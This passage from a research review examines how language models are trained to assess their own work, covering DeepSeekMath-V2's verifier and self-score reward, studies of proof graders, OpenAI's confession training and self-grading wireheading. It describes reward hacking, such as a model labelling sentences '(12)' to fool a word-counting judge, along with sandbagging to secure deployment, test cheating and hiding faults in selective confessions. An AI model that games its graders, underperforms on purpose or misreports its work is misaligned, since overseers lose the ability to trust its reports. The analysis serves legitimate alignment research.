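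Human grading needs several raters per answer. *Poolwise* (2026) estimates the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at about 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness. Wang and colleagues used at least three raters per response and excluded about half of the annotations during quality control. In the final data, the weighted kappa between raters was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Raters disagree too much on those last two attributes to provide a firm target for a model's self-scores, so a poor result would be hard to interpret.

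Even careful human ratings don't settle whether an answer is true. The HelpSteer2 raters' correctness scores almost duplicate their helpfulness scores, so the correctness scores may largely reflect a general impression of the response. The raters also lacked programming expertise, so the dataset leaves out most prompts that contain code. A better test would use factual requests and have specialists check each claim against sources, to see whether a high self-score for correctness goes with fewer false claims.

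## Proofs and self-graded proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so it gives a firmer test of self-assessment than advice or a story does. But a grader can't just compare a proof with a stored answer, because one problem can have many valid proofs and a flawed argument can reach the right result. The grader must read every step. In DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in November 2025, a trained verifier does most of this reading. The model that generates proofs earns a quality reward when the verifier accepts its proof, and a smaller agreement reward when its grade for its own proof matches the verifier's.

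### Training a verifier on expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website with a large archive of contest mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. It tended to write short, error-prone ones, so they prompted it to revise its work over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the results:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
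- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

A proof that relies on a published result must also prove that result to get full marks.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis of the proof's flaws and then gives the proof a score. Its reward in reinforcement learning is 1 − |v − e|, where v is its score and e is the expert's, or zero if its output has the wrong format.

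Under this linear formula, the verifier gets the highest average reward by outputting the median of its predicted distribution over the three possible scores. Suppose an expert would give a proof 1 with a probability of 45%, 0.5 with 10% and 0 with 45%. Outputting 0.5 gives an average reward of 0.55, while outputting either extreme gives 0.50. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the proof has minor errors, or that it is probably either perfect or worthless and the verifier can't distinguish the two cases.

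### Checking that the reported flaws exist

A verifier can also give a flawed proof the right score while citing invented flaws, which don't help anyone repair the proof. Shao and colleagues point out that their first verifier could do this and still earn full reward, as long as its score matched the expert's.

Their remedy is meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce those ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are invented, 0.5 if only some are invented or if its wording or score is wrong, and 1 otherwise. The verifier's reward then became the product of the format check, the agreement with the expert's score and this meta-score. Shao and colleagues trained the improved verifier on both tasks, so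 one model can check both proofs and analyses of proofs.

On held-out proofs, the average meta-score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned the meta-scores, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ones, so some increase was likely even if the analyses had only become better at satisfying the meta-verifier. The paper doesn't include expert ratings of the analyses from before and after training, which would have shown whether they had improved.

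Meta-verification also catches only flaws that an analysis reports wrongly. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors, so the agreement term has to catch missed flaws. This works during verifier training, because the agreement term then uses an expert's score. During generator training, the term uses the verifier's own score instead.

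### A generator that grades its own proof

Before it was trained to assess its own proofs, the generator could improve a proof when given outside criticism. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They don't report how often this happened.

DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses this by making self-assessment part of the task. The generator's prompt includes the verifier's scoring rubric and an instruction to fix any flaws the generator can find before it finishes. The generator writes a proof, then evaluates it in the same format as the verifier's analyses, ending with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" and describes the worst possible response as a wrong solution presented as correct.

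Let g be the verifier's grade for the proof, s the generator's self-score and m the meta-score for its written evaluation. The reward is

R = F × (0.76 × g + 0.24 × (1 − |s − g|) × m)

where F is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise. The paper gives no reason for the weights 0.76 and 0.24. The table shows the reward when the meta-score is 1.

| Verifier's grade | Self-score 1 | Self-score 0.5 | Self-score 0 |
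|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (valid) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof and grades it as valid earns a reward of 0. If it finds the flaw and reports it, it earns 0.24. If it repairs the proof until only minor errors remain and grades the result accurately, it earns 0.62, and a full repair earns 1.00. The reward therefore rises most when the generator finds flaws early enough to fix them. Shao and colleagues describe this as making the model aware of its reward function, so that it can raise its reward by reasoning instead of by blind trial and error.

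The meta-score stops the generator from earning the 0.24 by saying only vaguely that its proof is flawed. If the generator gives a failed proof 0 but describes a flaw that doesn't exist, the meta-score is 0 and so is the reward.

### A verdict, not a probability

Suppose the verifier gives only grades of 0 and 1, the meta-score is 1, and a proof has chance p of passing. Claiming success earns a reward of 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails, for an average of p. Admitting failure earns 0.76 if the proof passes and 0.24 if it fails, for an average of 0.24 + 0.52p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.5.

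| Chance of passing | Claiming success | Admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

As with other linear agreement rewards, the self-score indicates whether the proof is more likely to pass than to fail. The generator may therefore give itself full marks and stop revising when the proof's chance of passing is just above 50%.

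In this table, a higher chance of passing always means a higher reward. Below p = 0.5, each extra percentage point adds 0.52 of a point, the difference between the two weights, and above p = 0.5 it adds a full point. As long as the meta-score is 1, the model gains nothing by writing a bad proof on purpose, which some reward formulas encourage.

The generator has slightly less incentive to admit flaws when it can't describe them well. An evaluation that reports no flaws normally gets a meta-score of 1 automatically, while one that reports flaws risks a lower score. If admissions get an average meta-score of m, claiming success earns more than admitting flaws once p exceeds m/(1 + m). This threshold is 0.46 when m = 0.85 and 0.33 when m = 0.5. A lower m therefore encourages the generator to claim success, the habit that training was supposed to break.

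A low meta-score also creates a small incentive to give up. An empty proof with an accurate admission gets a reward of 0.24. A real attempt gets about 0.23 on average if it has a 5% chance of passing and the generator's descriptions of its flaws get an average meta-score of 0.85. Giving up gets the higher reward whenever the chance of passing is below about 6%, or below about 19% if the average meta-score is 0.5. Shao and colleagues don't report any such behaviour, and partial progress that gets a grade of 0.5 would reduce the incentive further.

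The agreement reward also changes what the generator learns from problems that it can't solve. Suppose the generator fails a problem in all eight attempts and admits failure in two of them. If the reward were for the proof alone, all eight attempts would get zero, and the generator would learn nothing from them under GRPO. With DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, the two attempts with admissions get 0.24 and the others get zero, so training makes the admissions more probable. It also makes the flawed proofs that precede them more probable, because the reward covers the whole response. If the generator had instead written valid proofs in two of the other six attempts and said they were valid, the group's average would rise to 0.31, above the 0.24 for an admission, and training would make the same admissions less probable.

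### What the generator earns for a flaw the verifier misses

Every reward so far depends on the verifier's grade. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw in a proof and gives the proof a 1. A generator that claims the proof is valid earns 1.00. A generator that finds the flaw and gives itself a 0 earns 0.76, because its self-score disagrees with the grade. Honesty lowers its reward by 0.24, the same amount that dishonesty would if the verifier had caught the flaw.

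The meta-score offers no protection, because the evaluation that reports no flaws gets full marks by rule. The evaluation that describes the real flaw might also get full marks, but the agreement term multiplies its meta-score by zero. The same model, the improved verifier, also grades the proof and rates the generator's evaluation.

The warning in the prompt that "we will know" is thus true only of cheating that the verifier can detect.

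### Labels without people

Like V1's checker, the verifier has to be updated as the generator changes, so Shao and colleagues train in rounds. In each round they train the verifier, then start the generator from its weights. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines the previous round's proving and checking skills. They create this checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a filtered selection of generated outputs.

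This arrangement gives the generator the verifier's skill at finding flaws, and presumably its blind spots too. If the verifier misses a certain kind of false step, a generator that starts from the same weights will probably miss it too, and so will the next round's verifier.

New proofs also need new labels. At first, experts provided them, with the help of the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds an automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely:

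1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports flaws, the system runs m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. The system takes the analyses that give the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. The system discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

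The paper doesn't give the values of n, m and k. The procedure rests on the reasonable assumptions that more attempts find more flaws and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is only about 4%.

The calculation fails for a flaw that the verifier can't detect. The chance of finding it is still zero after 64 attempts or 6,400, so the proof gets a label of 1. The proof also gets a label of 1 if an analysis reports the flaw but most of the meta-verifications reject the report. Conversely, a valid proof gets a low label if the verifier reports a flaw that isn't there and the meta-verifier confirms it.

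If a flawed proof is wrongly labeled as correct, the next verifier earns full reward for passing it and none for giving it a 0. Training then reduces any small chance the verifier had of noticing the flaw. A later section works through a numerical example of such an error.

The rules don't cover a proof in which only one or two analyses find a confirmed flaw. These are probably the most subtle cases, and the system presumably discarded them in the last two rounds because no experts were involved. The verifier would then have trained mostly on proofs whose flaws it could already find fairly reliably.

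Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they don't give the agreement rate, the number of proofs checked or a breakdown by type of error. The agreement rate is the most important figure missing from the paper, because these checks are the only direct link between the final rounds of training and human judgement.

### Results graded by the system's own verifier

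The paper's results fall into two groups according to who graded the proofs. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs in the experiments most directly relevant to self-assessment.

One of these compared single attempts at 91 unpublished problems, at about the level of the Chinese national high-school league. The verifier analysed each proof eight times and decided by majority vote. DeepSeekMath-V2 did better than GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek had trained its generator for many steps to score well with this line of verifiers, and the other companies hadn't trained theirs that way. The lead could come partly from better proofs and partly from a closer fit to the verifier's scoring, and the comparison can't separate the two.

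Another experiment tested whether self-scores help with revision. For each of 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Shao and colleagues started 32 separate attempts. In each attempt, the generator wrote a proof, graded it and revised it until it gave the proof a 1 or had made eight tries. The average grade rose with the number of tries allowed. When they used the self-scores to pick one of the 32 proofs, the chosen proof had a much higher grade than average.

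Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator "can reliably differentiate between high-quality and flawed proofs". The experiment supports the narrower claim that the generator's self-scores predict its verifier's grades, which is what the agreement reward trained them to do.

### Results graded by experts

For their strongest results, Shao and colleagues used much more computation. The final generator writes 64 proofs of a problem and then, acting as verifier, analyses each one 64 times. It takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight analyses (preferably ones that report flaws), and writes a new proof from each proof-analysis pair. The search stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

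| Contest | Problems | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | 11, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 points |

The IMO and Chinese results are at gold-medal level. The best human score on that Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded the system on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind. DeepSeek's system beat Google's gold-medal system on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half. The news site Red Hot Cyber, citing informal reports, gives its scores on the two halves as around 99% and 61.9%.

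These results are strong evidence that the verifier is useful. A search guided by a bad verifier would have settled on wrong proofs, but this search found correct proofs for 20 of the 24 contest problems. The results don't show how accurate an ordinary self-score is, because the search relied on the average of 64 separate analyses, which gives a finer measure of confidence than a single verdict. Experts also saw only the best proof from a very large pool.

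DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to checking the generator's self-assessment against human grading in one sentence, which reports that the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses and that for the others the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs". Four problems in these three contests were not fully solved. The paper doesn't state whether any faulty proof also passed all 64 analyses. The experts who graded the proofs worked with DeepSeek, so their grading wasn't independent.

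A more informative test would have outside mathematicians grade a few hundred ordinary single attempts on the same three levels, and would count how often each self-score occurs with each expert grade. The most important count would be of proofs that the generator and the verifier both scored 1 and the mathematicians scored 0.

### How well language models grade proofs

Studies of other proof graders suggest how large that number might be. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 proofs that language models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Eleven models then judged the same proofs, and the table shows results for six of those models. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also matched the expert's.

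| Model | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects flawed proofs | Rejects flawed proofs for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Even the strictest graders here accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs. The effect on a reward depends on how many of the proofs are valid. If three in ten were valid, nearly half of the proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted would be flawed, so a generator that predicted this grader perfectly would be wrong about the validity of almost half of its accepted proofs.

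These rates are probably worse than a grader would achieve on typical proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs that a smaller verifier had judged inconsistently. The rates are also for single judgements, and the study did not test DeepSeekMath-V2. But training may well push a generator to produce more and more of these borderline proofs.

Skill at proving didn't guarantee skill at checking. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems but accepted 62% of the flawed proofs. A system that uses one model for both jobs may therefore need to train it separately for each.

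Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, but their meta-verifier differs from DeepSeek's. It receives an expert's analysis of the proof, including which steps are wrong, and penalizes the verifier for missing flaws. The analysis makes this task easy, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. This method closes the gap left by DeepSeek's instructions, but it needs an expert analysis for every training proof (they used about 2,000), an expense that DeepSeek's automatic labels were meant to avoid.

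Agreement with expert labels can be misleading too. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, examined a public collection of proofs with human labels. They wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics. It accepts a proof if the text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't mention a triangle, and rejects all others. The rule matched the labels 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs in the collection tended to separate sections with hyphens.

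They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to grade proofs by rewarding it for matching human labels, much as DeepSeek trained its first verifier. On a separate set of contest proofs, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions that reached the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mostly learned to spot poor style, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics better. A much larger model with more varied training data might learn more, and DeepSeek's contest results suggest that its verifier did. Still, a generator rewarded by such a grader could gain a lot by improving only its style.

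*QED* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes a system for open research problems in which a verifier based on GPT-5.5 checked 214 candidate proofs and accepted only 17, all of which specialists later confirmed. That is an impressive record on hard material, but the sample is small. Even if each accepted proof had a one in ten chance of being flawed, all 17 would be correct about one time in six. The figures also don't show how many valid proofs the verifier rejected.

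Strict grading can also reject valid proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system that checks each step of a proof, using 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. The system found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs, where simpler prompts had missed the planted errors, but it accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. It rejected one proof for dividing by the diagonal entries of a matrix, because the stated conditions allow those entries to be zero. The human expert had assumed they were positive, as people in that field usually do. Some disagreements between graders and experts arise in this way, because the rubric doesn't specify how much a proof may take for granted.

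### Later systems that use or change the reward

Within weeks, DeepSeek reused the dataset and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2 in training Speciale, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) further merges the roles of solver and grader. The model in training also grades answers to tasks that are hard to check, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek claims that this gives robust scores with few human annotations, but the method covers rubric-based tasks in general, and the report includes no separate test on proofs.

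Other groups have kept the verifier but dropped the self-score. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, SU-01, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader. A proof gets a reward of 1 if DeepSeekMath-V2 accepts it and 0 otherwise. SU-01 still practises finding and repairing errors in its own failed proofs, which are fed back to it as prompts, but it gets no reward for predicting its grade.

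The SU-01 team also guarded against outputs that exploit the grader. Before grading, a program looks for stray formatting marks, unbalanced markers around the model's reasoning and severe repetition, and replaces any response that has them with a harmless fallback. This blocks crude tricks, but not a well-formatted proof with a persuasive false step.

These systems are also related through their training. Speciale, which DeepSeek trained with the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward, generated the example solutions for SU-01. It also judged which problems were suitable for training a model at Nvidia. A systematic blind spot in DeepSeek's verifier could therefore spread to several models that appear to be independent.

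The best outside check on this family of methods is Nvidia's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which largely copied DeepSeek's reward but set the weights to 1 for the proof and 0 for the self-analysis. Its system instead got assessments from separate calls to a panel of verifiers. The paper doesn't explain the change in weights or compare the two versions, so the change isn't evidence that the self-score was useless.

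The system entered the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked its proofs. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cut-off, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers had estimated the total at about 32, and a jury of three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) later gave roughly the same total. The verifiers' small overestimate came entirely from the two problems the system had failed to solve, and the jury made the same error. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification".

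They also measured how much a larger or stricter panel helps by comparing several rules with the outside jury's verdicts on 300 proofs from practice problems. Two of the three verifiers were specialised versions of the same base model, one trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
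|---|---|---|
| Base model, 8 of 8 judgements | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| RL and SFT versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Requiring two differently trained verifiers to agree nearly eliminated false acceptances, but it also rejected four out of five correct proofs. This is reasonable in a search, where a rejected proof stays in the pool and a false acceptance ends the work on a problem. It would work poorly as a reward, because the generator would usually get nothing for a correct proof, and an agreement reward would teach it to predict the rejection.

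Requiring unanimity still let through two proofs that the jury had rejected. One had only a small formal error. The other got 0 out of 7 from the jury because it treated the columns of an array as interchangeable when they weren't, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Each of the three Nvidia verifiers had given that proof full marks in all eight of its judgements. Under DeepSeek's labelling rule, 24 analyses without a reported flaw would have made the proof a training example of a perfect proof.

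## Self-reports rewarded apart from the answer (OpenAI's confessions)

In DeepSeekMath-V2, a generator that reports a flaw its verifier missed loses reward, because its self-score no longer matches the grade. In December 2025, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a large reasoning model, to answer a request and then write a "confession", a separate report on whether the answer followed its instructions. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the answer's reward.

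### How a confession earns its reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure. Once the model has answered, a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) asks for a report containing:

- every explicit or implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
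- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

The judge, a separate reward model, scores how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well the report covers the uncertainties. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the judge sees the request, the answer and the confession. It doesn't need a label for whether the answer complied, so developers can use the method on almost any training task. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that confessions took up 25% of the training. In that portion, the model still answered the request, but only the confession earned a reward.

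The judge can read the confession, which is an important difference from the earlier systems. In Self-Evaluation Elicitation, the judge grades the answer without seeing the self-scores, so the generator can't alert it to a mistake. A confession can include evidence, such as the line of code that cheats a test, so the judge may recognise a fault it would otherwise have missed and reward the model for reporting it.

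### What the separation changes

Suppose a model can either attempt a hard task or decline it. The table gives invented average rewards for each choice.

| Choice | Answer's reward | Confession's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Decline | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Declining makes the confession easy, since the model plainly didn't do what the user asked. Training on the sum of the two rewards would therefore favour declining, as in confidence reward hacking. Separate rewards remove this incentive because only the reward in the first column trains the answer's tokens, and that reward is higher for an attempt.

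The separation also means that admitting a fault does not lower the model's reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds of the crime. The drawback is that confession training does not discourage the misbehaviour. If developers penalised answers on the basis of confessions, admitting a fault would once again lower the model's reward. ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training would favour both models that behave well and models that hide their misbehaviour.

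The answer and the confession remain linked in two ways: the confession is still trained towards a judge's opinion, and the same weights produce both outputs. Training the confession can therefore change later answers, much as masked training on self-scores lowered answer quality in some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to cut the second link by putting the self-reporting behaviour in an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapter is switched off while the model answers, so training it can't change the answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing weights, however, because the model that writes the confession can draw on its internal activations from writing the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They haven't yet measured how much this helps. One test they suggest is to compare confessions about the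 model's own answers with confessions about another model's.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those in its training. The tasks covered hallucination (stating invented facts), breaking instructions, cheating on tests and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal against the developer's wishes). One task asked for a script that would take essentially no time to run, which is impossible. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in eleven of the twelve evaluations.

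OpenAI gives an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, which is the share of all responses in which the model misbehaved and didn't confess. The share of misbehaviour that went unreported is higher and depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

The table shows the share of responses in each category on the five hallucination evaluations, as given in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*.

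| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

On these figures, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations. But the shares add up to only 95.3%, and if all the missing responses were unconfessed hallucinations, the figure would be 84%. False confessions were more common than missed ones. About 22% of the confessions were for answers with no hallucination, and a user who discarded every answer with a confession would lose about one in five sound answers.

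OpenAI attributes almost all the missed cases to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deception, but it still limits how useful confessions are, because a person relying on one wants to learn of mistakes whether or not the model noticed them.

### How training changed the confessions

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. They gave a separate judge model a definition of the bad behaviour in each evaluation and had it sort the confessions into five categories:

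- The confession names an objective that the answer failed because of the bad behaviour.
- It mentions the behaviour but doesn't count it as a failure.
- It is unsure whether the behaviour occurred.
- It doesn't discuss the behaviour.
- It claims that the behaviour didn't occur.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since even the untrained model rarely reported misbehavior in those cases. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name a failed objective and less likely to express only uncertainty.

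The exception was an evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where clear confessions became less common after training. The prompt states that the model won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer questions wrongly. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so in order to be deployed.

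A regression here is worrying because only a self-report could supply the motive, whereas anyone who checks the answers can see that they are wrong. The judge can't easily check a motive either, so a confession that lists the wrong answers but omits the reason may pass as complete.

### Training against a judge that can't count

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. In one example, a letter from a chef, sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was poor at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by adding "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at recognising answers that broke the rule.

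The confessions improved over the same period, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had broken the rule. Barak and colleagues report that accuracy was also high for compliant answers, so the model did not reach this rate by confessing every time.

The result shows that a separately rewarded self-report can become more truthful while the answer reward becomes less accurate. A combined reward like DeepSeekMath-V2's would have given the model a higher score for claiming success.

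But the experiment lacks an important control, a model trained on the same answers with no reward for confessions. In public discussion, the OpenAI researchers said they would expect such a model's confessions to stay about as accurate as at the start. A critic expected them to improve anyway, arguing that a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it. Without the control, it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

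The task also suits the method unusually well. The count is objective, and a judge that misses a miscounted sentence in a long letter can probably confirm the error once the confession quotes that sentence.

### When honesty is the easiest way to score

Barak and colleagues argue that fooling the confession judge is usually more work than telling it the truth, so their argument doesn't depend on the judge being hard to fool. In their example, a model faces a programming problem that it has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating the tests. Cheating therefore earns the higher average reward. But even if a false denial would also fool the judge half the time, the model does better to confess as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, and the model can support its confession by showing how it cheated.

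Let h be the chance that the judge accepts an accurate admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, an accurate admission has the higher expected reward when h > d. The difficulty of the original task doesn't appear in this condition. The table applies the condition to three kinds of fault, using invented figures.

| Fault | Admission accepted (h) | Denial accepted (d) | Higher average reward |
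|---|---|---|---|
| Code that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs | 0.95 | 0.50 | Admission |
| Subtle tampering with the data behind a result | 0.90 | 0.99 | Denial |
| A disputed reading of a vague instruction | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |

The first case is close to the word-count experiment. The fault is in one place, the model can identify it and the judge can confirm it. Barak and colleagues expect serious, intentional misbehaviour to be the easiest to prove. That seems right for crude cheating, but serious faults can also be well hidden. In the second case, the judge almost never detects the tampering and sometimes misreads the explanation, so it marks some accurate admissions as mistaken. Even a small risk of this error is then enough to make silence score higher on average than admission.

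A model can also confess selectively, listing several trivial lapses but leaving out the tampering. The report would look thorough and self-critical to a judge that hasn't detected the tampering. In response to this objection, the OpenAI researchers say they are shaping the reward to penalise such omissions heavily and exploring judges with more computation than the model they assess. Both measures lower d, but the penalty applies only if the judge detects the omission.

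If the model doesn't know that it erred, the comparison between h and d doesn't apply, because the model believes its own report that it complied. When the judge misses the error too, this report earns full reward and training reinforces it. When the judge catches the error, training may teach the model to check its work more carefully, for example by recounting the words while it writes the confession. It may also teach the model to confess more readily in general, which would add to the false confessions. The confession's section on uncertainties helps somewhat, because the model can flag a doubtful point there without deciding whether it broke a rule.

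### Objections from other researchers

Critics have connected the second row of the table to an older problem in AI safety known as eliciting latent knowledge, or how to get a model to report what it knows when its overseer can't check. A model could learn to report what it knows about its answer, or it could learn to report what the judge would conclude from reading it. Both habits earn the same reward when the judge can see a fault, but the second earns more when the judge can't. The judge's random errors should largely average out in training, but its consistent failures to notice a fault won't.

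The OpenAI researchers reply that a model would need to predict the judge almost perfectly to benefit from this. Admitting a fault is safer, because the model can't be sure which false statements will pass but can usually prove a true admission. They also hope that honest confession can become automatic through training on the many faults that are easy to verify, and then extend to faults that aren't. The reply is persuasive for present models and crude faults, but it weakens as models get better at predicting their judges. Whether honesty would extend to the harder cases is an open empirical question.

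Another objection is that the improvement, though real, may not reflect greater honesty. The evaluations gave the model reason to misbehave in its answer but little reason to lie about it afterwards. The OpenAI researchers agreed, and added that GPT-5 Thinking already confesses quite well without special training. They also examined the untrained model's missed confessions and found no intentional omissions. Training therefore had few if any deliberate lies to remove, and probably improved the confessions largely by making them more thorough and precise.

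That would still be useful, and it doesn't look like simple overfitting to the training judge, because the judge in the before-and-after comparison had a definition of one specific behaviour, while the training judge scored reports in general. A more demanding test would start with a model that lies when asked about its misbehaviour and measure whether confession training stops it. Related work suggests that some forms of training can help in such cases. *Split Personality Training* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (not the group behind *Confidence Before Answering*) in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. It also cites work at Anthropic in which honesty training in ordinary chat improved self-reports, so a separate output may not be needed.

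### Confessions beside other kinds of evidence

A simpler option is to ask for a self-report in the prompt, without training. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a record that the model wrote in the same output as its answer. The record repeated the account in the main text. This is one case study of an untrained report, so it doesn't show how a trained confession would do on the same task.

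Developers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought or both, and measured how well it detected various properties of the original model's behaviour. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though adding confessions sometimes helped. In many of the tests, the monitor had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't designed to reveal because it reports on compliance.

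Confessions work even when the model answers without any written reasoning, but their fixed format is a limitation. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might honestly answer everything the developers ask and still leave out a problem they never thought to ask about, which might have appeared by accident in a chain of thought.

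## When the model's own judgement is the reward

In OpenAI's confessions training, the judge can be wrong, but it is a separate model, so the model in training can't set its own score. Some training methods instead use the model's own verdict on its answer as the reward. A more generous verdict then raises the reward even if the answer stays the same.

### Why full marks always win

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats this as a case of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments on rats, which kept stimulating their own brains through electrodes instead of seeking food. In more familiar kinds of reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the goal poorly, so a better measurement can fix the problem. Wireheading calls for a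 design in which the agent can't control its reward.

In their self-grading problem, the model responds to a prompt with an answer and a self-score, s, between 0 and 1. The designer wants a good answer, but the reward is just s.

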